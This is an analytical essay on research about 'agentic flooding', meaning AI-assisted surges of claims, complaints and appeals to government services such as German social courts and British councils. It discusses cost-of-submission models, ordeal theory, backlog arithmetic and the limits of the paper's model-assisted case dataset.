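# GovAI's research on AI agents flooding government services

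## What GovAI published and what "agentic flooding" means

Agentic flooding is a surge in requests, caused by AI tools, that a public body struggles to handle. The requests may be benefit claims, complaints, appeals, lawsuits, planning objections or demands for official records. Most people who send them act in good faith, and making the process easier for them is good in itself. But many of the offices and courts that receive these requests already run close to capacity.

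A dispute over a German welfare benefit illustrates the idea. Suppose a jobcentre refuses to cover a claimant's full rent. The claimant can sue in a social court, which hears disputes about benefits and social insurance, and can ask for an urgent provisional ruling. Claimants pay no court fee, but before chatbots they had to write the application themselves, dictate it to court staff or find a lawyer. Lawyers are scarce in this field. The Hessisches Landessozialgericht, Hesse's higher social court, says in its annual report, *Die hessische Sozialgerichtsbarkeit 2025/2026* (2026), that few will act for the statutory flat rate and that people living on basic support cannot top it up.

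Now the same person can describe the problem to a free chatbot and send the court whatever comes back. According to the Sozialgericht Duisburg's *Pressebericht 2025* (2026), people without lawyers increasingly do this, either to overcome a language barrier or because specialist lawyers are scarce. The Duisburg court received 1,080 urgent applications in 2025, up from 705 the year before, and its president, Andreas Ostheimer, thinks AI accounts for much of the increase. Many of the texts are extremely long, and the judges regularly find references in them to rulings that do not exist. Judges in Hesse have to read such briefs in full and work through the argument, even if little of it is relevant to the claim.

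### The paper and its three answers

In *Characterizing Agentic Flooding of Government Services*, Schmitz, Hammond and Chan (2026) looked for surges of this kind in 12 countries. The paper lists Chris Schmitz at the Centre for Digital Governance at the Hertie School, a university in Berlin; Lewis Hammond at the Cooperative AI Foundation, which funds research on cooperation involving AI systems; and Alan Chan at the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), an AI policy research organisation. Schmitz did part of the work during a fellowship at GovAI, which lists the paper among its publications. The preprint appeared on 17 August 2026, and GovAI's page for it is dated 21 August. The Conference on AI, Ethics, and Society (AIES) accepted the paper for its meeting of 12–14 October 2026.

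The term is a little older than the paper. In Computer Weekly's *Flood warning* in April 2026, Tom Loosemore, a partner at the consultancy Public Digital, credited Schmitz with coining it. A month later, the Dutch research organisation TNO, working with Schmitz, called the same thing "service flooding" in *When AI floods government services*.

The paper has three questions, and the answers are roughly these:

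- Is flooding happening? Probably, and widely: the authors found 84 reported surges that fit the description, nearly all of them driven by language models writing text that people then submit by hand.
- How big is the risk? In the near term it is highest for services that are worth money to the applicant but have so far been hard to apply to, such as court claims and tax returns. (The authors offer a matrix of risk factors for rating any given service.)
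- How could governments respond? They can suppress demand or increase capacity, and either would probably be enough, but the measures that work fastest tend to shut people out.

GovAI's paper describes operational collapse as unlikely, because governments have got through earlier surges by making requests harder to submit and can do so again. Its concern is that they will respond this way. It therefore recommends that governments prepare early by auditing services, planning for digital identity and finding out which countermeasures are legal. Local Government Lawyer's article *Researchers warn of "agentic flooding" of public services with AI generated communications* is more alarming, opening with a warning that public authorities will soon run out of capacity unless they act quickly.

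### What counts as flooding

Under the formal definition, a surge in the volume or complexity of requests to a service is agentic flooding if AI agents interacting with the service cause it and it substantially strains the service. Suppose a government cuts a benefit and appeals double. If the same people would have appealed anyway, in much the same way, the surge fails the first condition, even if every one of them used a chatbot. A wave of AI-prepared tax returns fails the second condition if the tax office's software processes them without trouble. The authors set no threshold for "substantially", so borderline cases require judgement.

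Requests can meet both conditions whether or not they are justified. A wave of valid claims from people who previously hadn't heard of a benefit would count as flooding, and so would a wave of forged medical certificates. This distinguishes flooding from spam and fraud, and is a large part of why the remedies are awkward.

Causation is a much harder condition to establish. New cases at Hesse's social courts rose by almost 20% in 2025, from 17,067 to 20,330. The president of the higher court, Wilhelm Wolf, attributes this to a strained economy and rising living costs, and expects welfare reforms to raise the number further. He mentions AI mainly as a reason individual cases take more work. Ostheimer, in Duisburg, thinks AI is also largely responsible for the number of urgent cases. Both are describing first-instance social courts in Germany, and it's impossible to tell from the totals alone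 which explanation is better.

Schmitz and colleagues use "agent" more broadly than usual, to mean any system built on a language model that has some autonomy and some access to tools. They include ordinary consumer chatbots, since these can typically search the web. A narrower definition would have left them with very little to report. In 87% of their cases the mechanism is easily produced, legally fluent text, and they see no sign yet of more sophisticated use, such as software navigating a government website on its own. In most cases a chatbot drafts the text and a person sends it, so "agents interacting with the service" is a generous description. TNO's article uses the term more narrowly. It treats text-writing tools as the present problem and agents as something that could make it worse, for instance by telephoning an office with a synthetic voice or by searching for benefits and applying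 for them unprompted.

Loosemore came close to that second stage with a test on his own house. He asked OpenClaw, a program that can carry out tasks on a computer, whether his council tax band (the valuation bracket that sets a British household's local tax) was fair. It replied that his band was higher than those of all his neighbours and suggested next steps. He stopped it there and did not test the rest, but he believes it would have collected floor areas and past sale prices, written the appeal and sent it, for about 12p. The broad definition covers both Loosemore's appeal, which would have needed one click from him, and that of the Duisburg claimant, who still has to notice the problem, prompt the chatbot and file the result.

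"Government services" is just as broad. It covers welfare and other public services, as well as the courts, public consultations, complaints and freedom-of-information requests. This breadth lets the authors notice the same mechanism at work in institutions that rarely share what they learn, but it also groups very different harms together. An extra successful benefit claim costs the state money every month. An extra comment on a planning proposal only takes time to read, though a thousand of them may make the proposal look more popular than it is. A court has to decide every case, even hopeless ones. A fix that suits one of these services may be useless or unlawful in another.

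### More requests, or longer ones

Schmitz and colleagues split flooding into two types. In quantitative flooding more requests arrive. In qualitative flooding each request becomes longer or more complex.

A row over a go-kart track in Sydney is a good example of the first. As the advocacy group RadicalxChange tells it in *Building the Canals Before the Flood*, the track's lease came under threat, the operators appealed for help on social media, and their supporters, with help from AI, sent the council 3,682 submissions. The previous record for a development application was 800. By the operator's own count the submissions ran to 345,000 words, which sounds enormous but works out at about 94 words each. There were simply a great many of them. (Whether AI caused the surge is another matter. Track users with a grievance and a social media campaign might have broken the record anyway.)

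British councils are the opposite case. Deborah Evans, chief executive of an association representing 5,600 council lawyers, told the Guardian that complaints to local authorities used to run to about two pages and that most are now around ten times as long. The longest she knows of is 200 pages. According to Media Drum World's *AI clog* (2026), which relays the interview, people still complain about missed bin collections, adult social care and planning, but a chatbot tends to turn a grumble into a legal claim, sometimes citing statutes from another country. Evans's figures are a practitioner's impression, and nobody has published page counts to support them, though her position makes her well placed to judge.

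The two types multiply. An office that gets half as many complaints again, each taking twice as long to read, has three times as much reading to do. They also call for different fixes. A cap on the number of requests per person does nothing about a 200-page complaint. A word limit, which some organisations are considering according to TechRadar's *‘Everyone's got a free lawyer'*, would deal with the 200 pages and leave the Sydney council with all 3,682 submissions. (A cap might not have helped Sydney much either, if most of the submissions came from different people.)

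### The costs that AI lowers

All this rests on the idea of "administrative burden" from the study of public administration, which means the costs people bear when they deal with government. Researchers usually sort these costs into three kinds, which Matt Webb, who works on AI agents for the British government, describes in everyday terms in *Using administrative burden to assess new feature ideas*. Learning costs are the effort of finding out that a programme exists and how to apply. Compliance costs are the forms, proof of eligibility and appointments. Psychological costs are the stress, the stigma and the feeling of having lost control over one's affairs.

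Schmitz and colleagues match each of these to things an AI system could do. In condensed form:

| Cost | What the person faces | What an AI system could do | What it would need |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Learning | Complicated rules; benefits they have never heard of | Put the rules in plain language; watch for entitlements and send alerts | Room for long documents; web search on a schedule |
| Compliance | Legal writing, forms, supporting papers, deadlines | Draft the text, attach the papers, keep track of dates | The user's details; access to files and a calendar |
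| Psychological | Explaining the case again to every official; waiting without news; demeaning contact | Remember the whole case; check for updates; handle rejections and follow-up calls | Memory; web access; email and speech tools |

These are possibilities, and the surges found so far come overwhelmingly from one of them, drafting text. The bottom row mostly requires software that can keep working on a case for weeks without supervision. TNO points out that much of this technology already exists and that the public has been slow to adopt it, which suggests that adoption may matter more than further invention.

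Saving applicants effort can also create more work for somebody else. The Hessisches Landessozialgericht says that when a court writes back to a claimant with a question, it often has to send several reminders to get a reply. The reply is incomplete and comes with another long AI-written brief that contains new faulty citations. The court adds that claimants trust the chatbot's view of the law over its own. These claimants have certainly spent less effort on learning the rules, but it is less clear that they have learned them, and the judge has to sort out the resulting problems.

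Still, Webb notes, drawing on a review of the research, that these burdens fall hardest on people with the least money, time and practice at dealing with officials. He hopes that agents could take over much of the burden and so narrow the gap in who gets served. Anything a government does to raise the burdens again would work against that.

### Suppressing demand or adding capacity

Schmitz and colleagues divide the possible responses into two groups. Demand suppression means reducing the number of requests. A government can add friction, making requests harder or more expensive to submit, through measures such as a fee, a compulsory in-person appointment, a cap on requests or the closure of an online channel. It can also reduce what people stand to gain from a request by cutting the benefit, narrowing eligibility or fining people whose applications fail. Capacity increase means handling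 more requests by adding staff, using AI in the back office or redesigning the service, for example by replacing free text with structured forms or providing benefits without requiring an application.

The great advantage of friction is that it can be added quickly. A body that already takes payments can soon raise a fee, whereas a serious redesign needs money, cooperation between agencies and often new legislation, and can take years. A government that has not prepared will therefore tend to add friction once a surge is under way. But friction most deters poorer people and those less comfortable with computers, who are among those with the most to gain from a chatbot's help. RadicalxChange, which campaigns for capacity, objects that a barrier does not distinguish between a coordinated bot campaign and a person who can finally express what they meant.

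This debate is now under way over Germany's social courts. On 20 November 2026 the newspaper taz reported that the state justice ministers want measures against AI-generated urgent applications, possibly including a "protective fee". Wolf had already suggested in June that Hesse should rethink free access to the social courts. He argues that claimants who pay nothing have no reason to weigh their chances, so the courts have to decide hopeless and occasionally absurd claims. Fees would also raise what lawyers earn from these disputes, and a lawyer can talk a client out of a bad case or state a good one briefly. He also wants more court staff, and software to condense long briefs and check citations. In a report, Ostheimer asks for efficient answers that leave access to the law as it is.

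Wolf responds to the worry about equal access by saying that other German courts charge fees and grant legal aid to people who cannot pay. Legal aid would protect some claimants, but they would have to apply for it and show that they qualify, which means more paperwork for them and another request for the court to process.

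## Why cheaper requests could overload a service

Wolf's case for court fees assumes that people weigh what a lawsuit costs them against what they might win. Schmitz and colleagues start from much the same assumption. In a simple rational-actor model, a person submits a request when

*p* × *V* > *C*

where *p* is the chance of success, *V* is the value of success, and *C* is everything it costs to submit, counting time and worry as well as money. A court that charges no fee still has a *C*, and for most people it used to be quite large.

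Suppose a jobcentre refuses a woman €400, and she thinks an appeal has a one-in-four chance. The appeal is then worth €100 to her. If she would pay €150 to avoid the evening of writing and the worry that come with it, she lets the matter drop. An AI system could tip her the other way by changing any one of the terms:

- It drafts the appeal, and *C* falls to €30.
- It finds a better argument or a missing document, *p* rises to 40%, and the appeal is worth €160.
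- It notices that the jobcentre also owes her €250 for heating, *V* rises to €650, and the appeal is worth about €163.

Here *p* is the chance of success she believes she has. A chatbot that overstates her chances will therefore lead her to appeal just as reliably as one that improves them. Schmitz and colleagues write that claimants at German social courts now contest costly refusals more often because it has become easy, and that there is no evidence their chances have improved.

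The model also starts a little late, with somebody who already has an appeal in mind. Chatbots can put it there. mySociety's *Responding to AI-driven demand on public systems* gives the example of a chatbot that offers, unprompted, to draft a complaint. (mySociety is a British charity that runs websites for reporting potholes and requesting official records.)

The model describes individuals poorly. People put off forms, feel ashamed of claiming and misjudge their chances. Schmitz and colleagues accept that individuals rarely do what would benefit them most, but argue that the model often works well for a whole population. That may be partly because it assumes very little about each person. If habits and feelings stay roughly the same while applying gets easier, some people who were just short of applying will now apply, and hardly anyone who would have applied will stop. Reports to the city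 of Boston rose by 33% after it introduced an app for requesting municipal services, which is consistent with this, although reporting a broken streetlight is very different from suing a jobcentre.

The inequality doesn't show who the newcomers are. A fall in *C* will bring in some people with weak claims that were never worth an evening's work, and others with strong claims whose *C* was unusually high, for example because they are ill or read the language badly.

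### Ordeals as a filter

There is a respectable argument for leaving *C* high. In *Targeting Transfers through Restrictions on Recipients*, Nichols and Zeckhauser (1982) used the term "ordeal" for a cost that people must bear to qualify for help and that benefits nobody. Eyal and Herlitz use the word only for non-financial costs, such as long waits, travel and form-filling. A fee is different because the state receives the money.

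Nichols and Zeckhauser imagine two people who both qualify for a payment. One would gain 100 "utiles" (units of wellbeing) from it and the other only 10. If applying lowers a person's wellbeing by 11 utiles, only the first person applies, and still gains 89 overall. The payment then goes to the needier person without an official having to judge need.

Nichols and Zeckhauser also show that a restriction can benefit the person it restricts. In their example, a government wants to tax a high earner and give the money to a low earner, but it can observe only income, so the high earner might work less and pose as poor. If the recipient may earn as much as he likes, the government can transfer 1.25 before pretending becomes worthwhile. If it keeps his earnings below the level he would choose, pretending becomes less attractive, and it can transfer 1.575. The recipient's utility rises from 3.454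 to 3.500, and the two people's combined utility rises from 7.237 to 7.248. That is a small gain, and they warn that two-person examples probably overstate the gains available in practice.

This depends on the restriction being substantially harder for impostors than for the intended recipients. Written applications seem unlikely to meet that condition, since a confident, well-educated person with a weak case may find the form easier than someone in serious trouble does. Nichols and Zeckhauser concede that any workable restriction will let some impostors through and shut out some intended recipients.

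Zeckhauser (2020), in *Strategic sorting*, returned to the problem with queues for medical care. Waiting sorts patients well if everyone finds it about equally costly. It sorts them badly if one patient is a severely sick single parent with three young children and another rather enjoys an hour with a magazine. In Canada, patients waiting for treatment of eating disorders were more likely to drop out the longer they waited, and some of those with the riskiest medical histories went untreated. An ordeal also achieves little if people cannot judge how much they stand to gain, because they then bear the burden without sorting themselves. (Whether difficult applications deter the right people is something that field experiments can test.)

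If AI makes a form trivial for everybody, the form no longer screens out people with little to gain. The person with 10 utiles to gain now applies, and the office has to process the claim. But the person with 100 to gain saves the 11 utiles that filling in the form used to take, and people who couldn't complete it before now can. The theory of ordeals doesn't determine which effect is larger.

AI may instead make the form easy for some people and leave it hard for others. A hiring model in *Screening AI-equipped applicants* (Qian and Yu, 2026) suggests what could follow. In the model, an employer with a fixed number of jobs can see applicants' credentials but has to infer other qualities from written material such as cover letters. Applicants can inflate this material, and some can do so more easily because of a skill unrelated to the job. As applicants differ more in that skill, the letters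 lose their value for selection, and the best hiring rule approaches one that uses credentials alone. Qian and Yu prove this for every possible rule in their model, including rules that use lotteries.

An official who judges hardship from a claimant's letter is in a similar position to the employer, but the analogy is loose because the employer has a fixed number of places, whereas a benefits office normally has to pay everyone who qualifies. The proof also assumes that, among applicants with equal credentials, a knack for writing is unrelated to merit, and Qian and Yu themselves cite evidence that AI helps less able writers most. Their suggested remedy may apply to benefits better than the proof does. The employer admits applicants with strong credentials without asking for a letter, and considers letters from some of the others. A benefits office could likewise pay claimants based on their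 tax records when those are clear, and read letters only from people whose records are misleading.

### How a backlog grows

Take a hypothetical office that can process 1,000 requests a month and receives 950.

| | Requests received per month | Requests the office can process | Growth in backlog per month |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| At present | 950 | 1,000 | none |
| 20% more requests | 1,140 | 1,000 | 140 |
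| Each request takes 20% longer | 950 | about 833 | about 117 |
| Both | 1,140 | about 833 | about 307 |

The figure of 833 is 1,000 divided by 1.2. The table counts cases, which makes longer requests look less damaging than extra ones. Each longer request takes a fifth more work, so 117 of them take as long as 140 of the old kind. After a year, a new applicant would wait about seven weeks in either situation. An office that publishes only its case numbers will therefore make qualitative flooding look milder than it is. If both changes happen at once, the wait after a year is more than four months.

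The office falls behind quickly because it started with little spare capacity, so any increase in work of more than about 5% creates a backlog. If it had started with 800 requests a month, it could have handled 20% more requests or requests that took 20% longer, but not both. Schmitz and colleagues say public bodies tend to have little spare capacity for several reasons, including tight budgets, inefficiency and legal duties to keep overheads down. TNO adds that governments design services for an expected level of use, which in practice leaves out some entitled people who never apply. Money can run short too. Britain's Department for Work and Pensions bases its benefit budgets on past take-up, so an office could process every new claim promptly and still overspend.

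A real backlog would eventually stop growing at a steady rate, because managers would approve overtime or shorten their checks, and some applicants would give up because of the wait. When applicants give up, the queue has become an ordeal that nobody designed, with all the faults Zeckhauser found in waiting lists.

A limit on requests per person can't shorten long complaints, and it can stop a backlog from growing only if repeat senders account for enough of the extra requests. Suppose the 1,140 monthly requests come from 900 people who send one each and 24 people who send ten each. A limit of two per person cuts the total to 948, and the backlog stops growing. If 1,140 different people send one request each, the same limit changes nothing. Some services already have a built-in limit. Each taxpayer files one annual return, so AI can increase the number of returns only by bringing in people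 who didn't file before.

### Middlemen and hostile users

Claims companies have been lowering *C* for their clients since long before chatbots. They handle claims in exchange for a share of the proceeds. Schmitz and colleagues note that these companies have submitted templated claims in bulk for flight delays and for personal injuries in Britain. Some companies now advertise AI for this purpose.

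The same inequality describes the company, with different numbers in it. Say a claim is worth £100, succeeds one time in five and earns the company a quarter of any payout. The company can expect £5 per claim, so it will file as many as it can find at a cost of less than £5 each. Its client, who expects £15 and has only to sign a form, has little reason to ask whether the claim is any good. Drafting by AI lowers the company's cost per claim and makes smaller and weaker claims worth filing. (A fee charged to the company instead of the client would push that cost back up.)

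Vexatious litigants, people who file large numbers of meritless lawsuits, fit the model less well. They may hope to win, but they may also value the fight or the trouble it causes an opponent, in which case a low *p* does not deter them. They are entitled to bring each case, but the cases together overwhelm the court. Schmitz and colleagues argue that the effort of filing has so far kept such people rare enough for courts to deal with them one at a time, and that AI could make them much more common.

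A request meant to paralyse an agency only has to take up staff time, even if it is rejected. TNO gives the examples of fake emergency calls and bulk freedom-of-information requests. The theory of ordeals doesn't help here, because hostile senders may be the most willing to put in the effort. A form that takes 11 utiles of effort deters someone who stands to gain 10, but not a saboteur who values the disruption at more than 11.

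### Congested bureaucracy

Guzman Piedrahita, Banerjee and colleagues (2026) call this problem "congested bureaucracy" in *AI Poses Risks to Democratic and Social Systems*, as part of a larger account of how institutions might fail. Public administration has relied on the effort of writing a comment or an appeal to keep the number of submissions within what its staff can read. AI lets one person produce many plausible, distinct submissions with almost no extra effort, but the staff have no more time to read them.

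Organisations outside government also depend on effort to limit what they receive. The science fiction magazine Clarkesworld stopped accepting new submissions in 2023 because so many were AI-generated, according to Schneier on Security's *AI-Generated Text and the Detection Arms Race* (2026). Many public bodies have a legal duty to deal with what arrives, so they may be unable to pause intake as a magazine can.

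Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues describe the result as a congestion game, in which each participant's use of a shared resource slows it down for the others. The resource here is the state's attention, and each group does best by submitting more so that officials notice it, but when every group does this, all are worse off. This seems a good description of a public consultation but a less convincing one of a benefits office, where sending the same claim twice gains a claimant nothing and the queue grows mainly because more people join it.

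GovAI's main historical example did not involve AI. After the 2020 American election, activists coordinated a wave of public-records requests to local election offices. Maricopa County in Arizona had to move substantial staff time from running elections to finding documents. This shows that determined people could already overload an office without AI, but not how much easier AI makes it.

Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues think the agency would then probably demand more complicated formats or sell faster treatment, which favours whoever can most easily comply or pay. In the extreme case, it could ignore whole classes of submission or seek rules that release it from the duty to reply. All of this can happen even if every chatbot's submissions are honest, polite and lawful.

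They also identify a problem that would remain even if the agency could verify every sender and read every word. Officials have tended to treat a coherent, well-argued letter as a sign that the writer cares and has thought about the matter, but a chatbot can produce such a letter in a minute. The agency may misjudge what the public wants even if none of the letters is fraudulent.

### Gain, transfer or waste

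Whether extra demand is a bad thing depends on what the requests are for, and mySociety divides them into three types.

The first type of request brings a private benefit, which goes almost entirely to the person asking. For example, when someone claims a state benefit they are entitled to, the extra request transfers money from taxpayers to a person the law meant to have it. That is also a gain if one thinks, as Nichols and Zeckhauser do, that help should go to the people to whom an extra pound means most. If the claimant isn't entitled, the claim wastes both sides' time. Grant applications bring a private benefit too, but the applicants compete for a fixed pot, so a thousand extra applications change who wins and add a lot of reading without adding any money. The British Academy, which funds research in the humanities and social sciences, deals with this by choosing partly at random among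 applications that score above a threshold, which saves both sides the work of separating them further.

Requests with a collective benefit also help other people. When one resident reports a pothole, the neighbours don't have to, and when an agency publishes its answer to a records request, the next person can read it. mySociety argues that making these requests easier is partly self-correcting, because each answer removes some future demand. It has a stake in the argument, since its own sites publish requests and reports for this reason. But the correction works only if people find the earlier answer. mySociety worries that chatbots weaken this effect by helping each user separately, so that many people report the same pothole unnecessarily.

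In zero-sum interactions, one side's success is the other's failure. mySociety gives the example of planning, where objectors and developers can both use AI to write more, and argues that making submissions easier then burdens everyone and benefits nobody. That seems a little too strong. An objection may tell the council something it didn't know, such as that the site floods. The sides may also have started out unequal. As the essay on Schneier on Security points out, the rich and powerful have long been able to hire people to write persuasively for them. If a chatbot gives objectors the help that developers already get from consultants, the decision may be fairer even though the council has more to read. The same essay warns that lobbyists can use the same tools to pass off many letters as the opinions of separate citizens. mySociety's warning is most convincing where officials treat the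 number of letters as a measure of public feeling, because each letter written without effort makes that measure less reliable.

### The size of the effect

The submission model predicts that requests will rise when the cost of submitting falls. The size of the increase depends on how many people expect to gain more than the new cost but less than the old one, and the model doesn't include that number.

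Zeckhauser shows that the best size of ordeal can depend heavily on the elasticity of demand, which is the percentage by which demand falls when the price rises by 1%. In his example, a service costs 10 to provide and users pay 1. With an elasticity of 2, the best ordeal imposes a burden equivalent to 17, more than the service costs to provide. With an elasticity of 0.11, it is best to have no ordeal.

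Suppose instead that AI halves the total cost of submitting a request to the hypothetical office, which receives 950 a month. If demand follows the curve in Zeckhauser's example with an elasticity of 0.11, requests rise by about 8%, to 1,025, and the backlog grows by 25 a month, which a little overtime would clear. With an elasticity of 2, requests quadruple to 3,800 a month.

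## The 84 reported surges GovAI collected

Nobody keeps a register of public services that chatbots have overloaded, so Schmitz and colleagues made one, mostly by having language models search the web and review the results. The register is their main evidence that flooding is already happening.

### How the search worked

The search covered six European countries (Britain, France, Germany, the Netherlands, Denmark and Estonia), three Asian ones (Japan, South Korea and Singapore), and Australia, Brazil and the United States. Schmitz and colleagues chose countries that commonly report publicly on how their administrations perform, and wanted a mix of administrative traditions and levels of digital government. For example, Denmark, Estonia, Singapore and South Korea have mandatory digital identity systems, while Brazil, Japan and the Netherlands rely more on non-digital processes.

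GovAI looked at the same 13 domains in every country. It took ten of these, including benefits, tax and housing, from the categories on the British, American and French governments' service websites. It added public participation, regulatory complaints and access to information because people can flood these channels too.

The work then went in four steps:

1. For each of the 156 combinations of country and domain (French health services, say), Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro searched the web for services that might be experiencing AI-driven surges. It named 2,288, or about 15 per combination. Schmitz discarded 78 of them and kept 2,210.
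2. A cheaper model, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, researched each candidate and filled in a standard record. This covered how people submit requests, how AI could help them, yearly volumes from 2018 to 2025, who blames AI and what the government did about it.
3. Gemini 3.1 Pro, under instructions to be sceptical, read the record and recommended including the case, dropping it or doing more research. The second and third steps could repeat up to five times with no human involved.
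4. Schmitz went through the cases himself and included each one, dropped it or sent it back with comments. He ended up with 84.

All this cost about $200 in model fees. The models tended to invent web addresses when asked for sources, so the software took the addresses from the search tool's records, and the researchers visited the pages to confirm key figures. The sceptical reviewer had no web search, so it could detect a gap or a contradiction in a record but couldn't look up whether a claim was true.

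A case had to pass three tests to get in:

- There must be a plausible and specific way for AI to make the request easier, such as a chatbot drafting a complaint that the user can send online. Schmitz and colleagues judged this themselves.
- Demand must have changed in a way that this mechanism could explain, according to official statements or actions or another high-quality source. Any volume figures must show the change too, but rising figures are not enough by themselves.
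- Somebody outside the project must have attributed the change to AI. This can be a government source or a reputable third party, meaning an established news outlet, a professional publication or peer-reviewed research.

The requirement that an outside source attribute the surge to AI excluded more candidates than any other. If requests to an office have tripled but nobody has publicly blamed AI, the office isn't in the dataset.

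None of the three tests directly measures strain on the service, which is half of the definition of flooding. Schmitz and colleagues say they wanted evidence for both halves, but they also describe the impact so far as moderate, and some of the 84 services may be coping well enough. In the abstract, the researchers describe the cases as "potential", which seems accurate.

### What turned up

The 84 cases come from 11 jurisdictions, so at least one of the 12 countries had none. Courts and legal services account for 19 cases, regulatory complaints for ten and benefits for nine. Some cases involve individuals cheating for personal gain, for instance with AI-generated medical certificates, and a few involve organised campaigns.

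Schmitz and colleagues classify 50 cases as quantitative flooding and 76 as qualitative, with 42 in both groups. Subtracting the overlap gives a clearer picture:

| What changed | Cases |
| --- | --- |
| Only the number of requests | 8 |
| Only their length or complexity | 34 |
| Both | 42 |

In nine out of ten cases the requests became longer or more complex, and cases where only their number grew are rare. This fits the findings that chatbots wrote the text in 87% of cases and that there was no evident case of software filing requests on its own.

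Officials say AI is involved in 58 of the 84 cases. In the other 26, only third parties say so.

### How governments responded

Governments took some explicit action in 56% of cases, or 47 of the 84. Often they did no more than publish guidance on using AI. The more substantial responses fall into three groups, and one case can belong to several of them:

| Response | Cases | Examples |
| --- | --- | --- |
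| AI tools for staff | 21 | Analysing the sentiment of public comments; detecting fake medical certificates |
| Added friction | 14 | Blocking some submissions by internet address |
| Redesign | 13 | A service for checking that case numbers are genuine |

The redesigns were all small changes of this kind, and nobody rebuilt a service. The vast majority of the AI tools handle a single step in the process.

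AI tools are half again as common as friction in these counts, but this is weak evidence against the paper's prediction that governments will fall back on friction. The paper predicts this for acute surges, when officials have no time for anything else. The strain is still moderate, so officials still have time to run a pilot or write guidance.

Schmitz and colleagues also write that the responses so far appear effective, but this is hard to assess because they did not measure whether any of them worked. One of their examples is Australia reintroducing fees for freedom-of-information requests, but elsewhere in the paper they say the government had only considered this.

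### What 98% agreement is worth

Schmitz followed the reviewing model's recommendation in 2,182 of the 2,210 cases, which the paper gives as 98%. This agreement is only limited support for the method, because the model recommended dropping 95% of the cases, and someone who dropped every case unread would have agreed with it that often.

It would be more useful to know how often Schmitz agreed when the model wanted to keep a case. The paper doesn't give this number, but a rough estimate is possible. If the model recommended dropping 95% of 2,210 cases, it wanted to keep about 110. Only 84 made it into the dataset, so Schmitz must have rejected at least 26 of the 110, and that accounts for nearly all of his 28 disagreements. He probably overruled the model on about a quarter of the cases it wanted to include. (This assumes that every case ended with a recommendation to keep or drop it. The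 published percentages are also rounded, so the true share could be nearer a fifth.)

I would not hold this against the dataset's final list.

It suggests that Schmitz read the proposed cases critically. It also means that the list depends heavily on one person's judgement, because the model was evidently unreliable at identifying which cases belonged there. No second person coded the cases independently, and nobody compared the models' coding with a human's. Such checks are feasible. *Agent Benchmarks Fail Public Sector Requirements* (Rystrøm, Schmitz and Korgul, 2026) analysed more than 1,300 papers with a partly automated method that experts had validated.

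The roughly 2,100 rejected cases are harder to assess, because nobody knows how often the cheaper model missed evidence that AI was blamed. For example, if the model, working from English prompts, failed to find a press release in which a Japanese ministry blamed AI for a surge, the record would contain no attribution. The reviewing model would then recommend dropping the case, and Schmitz would have little reason to disagree.

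### Surges that nobody noticed

People usually blame AI when they see signs of it. Councils recognise chatbot complaints by their length, bullet points and stock phrases, according to Media Drum World. A form made up of tick boxes and short fields shows no such signs if an AI system fills it in correctly. The office would notice only that more forms were arriving, which could have many other causes.

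Differences in how often officials notice surges could badly distort the results. Suppose AI had caused 100 surges in services that accept free text and 100 in services that use structured forms. If officials noticed half of the free-text surges but only one in 20 of the form surges, the search could find at most 50 free-text surges and five form surges. If it found them all, about 91% of the cases would involve free text, although free text accounted for only half of the real surges.

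Those numbers are invented, but Schmitz and colleagues raise the same possibility to explain their 87%. Their other explanation is that text generation is more mature and easier to get than software that can operate a website. Both are probably true, but the dataset can't separate their effects.

The lack of cases involving autonomous software is weak evidence that none occurred, because a program that completed a form properly would look much like a person. In *AI Agents Targeted U.S. and Canadian Government Websites*, Cable, Chiu and colleagues (2026) found AI agents trying to retrieve public data from government websites, which is different from filing requests.

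Only 25 of the 84 cases have a yearly series of volume figures. Since 50 cases count as quantitative, at least half of those have no such series in the dataset to support the claim that requests rose.

The available series are hard to interpret. Schmitz and colleagues plot 12 of them, and some start rising before the release of ChatGPT in late 2022. Chatbots can't have started those rises, though they may have made them steeper. A complete series has only eight points, three of them from full years after the release, and the earlier years include the pandemic, so only a large change in the trend would stand out.

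### Whether the attributions are independent

Schmitz and colleagues answer these doubts by pointing out that the cases span many countries, services and news outlets, and that in most of them the affected body itself says AI is involved. If AI were not behind the surges, they argue, all these sources would have had to make the same mistake independently.

That is a good argument that at least some of the surges are real, but it is less helpful for working out how many. If each attribution independently had a 30% chance of being wrong, the chance that all 84 were wrong would be negligible, but about 25 would be wrong on average, and the dataset wouldn't show which.

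One reason to doubt that the reports are independent is that officials in different places draw the same inference from the same kind of evidence. Berliner Abendblatt's *Antragsflut* reports that Berlin's labour court had already received more than 16,000 cases in 2026, about as many as in all of 2024. A spokeswoman said the court had not examined the role of AI, but staff were noticing more filings that looked AI-written. The head of a German insurance ombudsman service described applicants who suddenly switch from brief notes to long letters full of case law, but stressed that this proves nothing. Schmitz himself told the reporter that causality is extremely hard to establish.

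The officials are probably right that claimants are using chatbots, but that doesn't show that chatbots increased the number of claims. Most of the Berlin court's cases in 2025 were challenges to dismissals, which can rise when employers cut jobs, whether or not claimants use chatbots. Officials in different places can independently make the same mistake if they see odd-looking text alongside a rising caseload and conclude that chatbots caused the rise.

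The public bodies may also share a motive for attributing surges to AI. Schmitz and colleagues found overworked officials asking for bigger budgets and looser legal duties to respond. AI is a convenient explanation for anyone making such a request, because it is new and outside the office's control. That explanation may well be correct, but a shared motive makes the bodies' statements less independent of one another.

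Attributions to AI also spread from one source to another. In April 2026, Computer Weekly cited benefit appeals as an example of demand that AI might be driving, apparently taking the figure from a dashboard Schmitz had built. The project's rules count an established news outlet as an outside source, so a later search could return the researchers' own suggestion as confirmation. The dataset is public, so anyone could check whether this happened, starting with the 26 cases that rest only on third parties.

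The same institutions come up in the wider discussion. TNO repeats warnings from Britain's Financial Ombudsman Service and Germany's highest social court. It is also building a database of examples with the Hertie School through an open call. A single warning from a prominent court can appear in many articles and may influence how other officials interpret their own caseloads.

Officials who have seen no surge don't appear in the dataset. After the president of Germany's Federal Social Court reported that AI-written applications were increasing, members of parliament asked the federal government whether it knew of a similar increase in other branches of the courts. The Deutscher Bundestag's *Einsatz, Chancen und Risiken künstlicher Intelligenz in der Justiz* (2026) records the government's reply in May 2026 that it knew people were using AI to write filings but had no concrete findings of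 a recent increase and no reliable figures. The government didn't deny an increase, and its answer concerned different courts, but a search for attributions will find the court president's warning and not the government's answer.

These problems weaken the qualitative cases less. When a complaint grows from two pages to 20 and is full of a chatbot's stock phrases, the text is decent evidence that AI made it longer. To attribute a rise in the number of complaints to AI, an official would have to know how many people would have complained anyway. The evidence that AI is making requests longer is therefore stronger than the evidence that it is producing more of them.

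### What the paper claims

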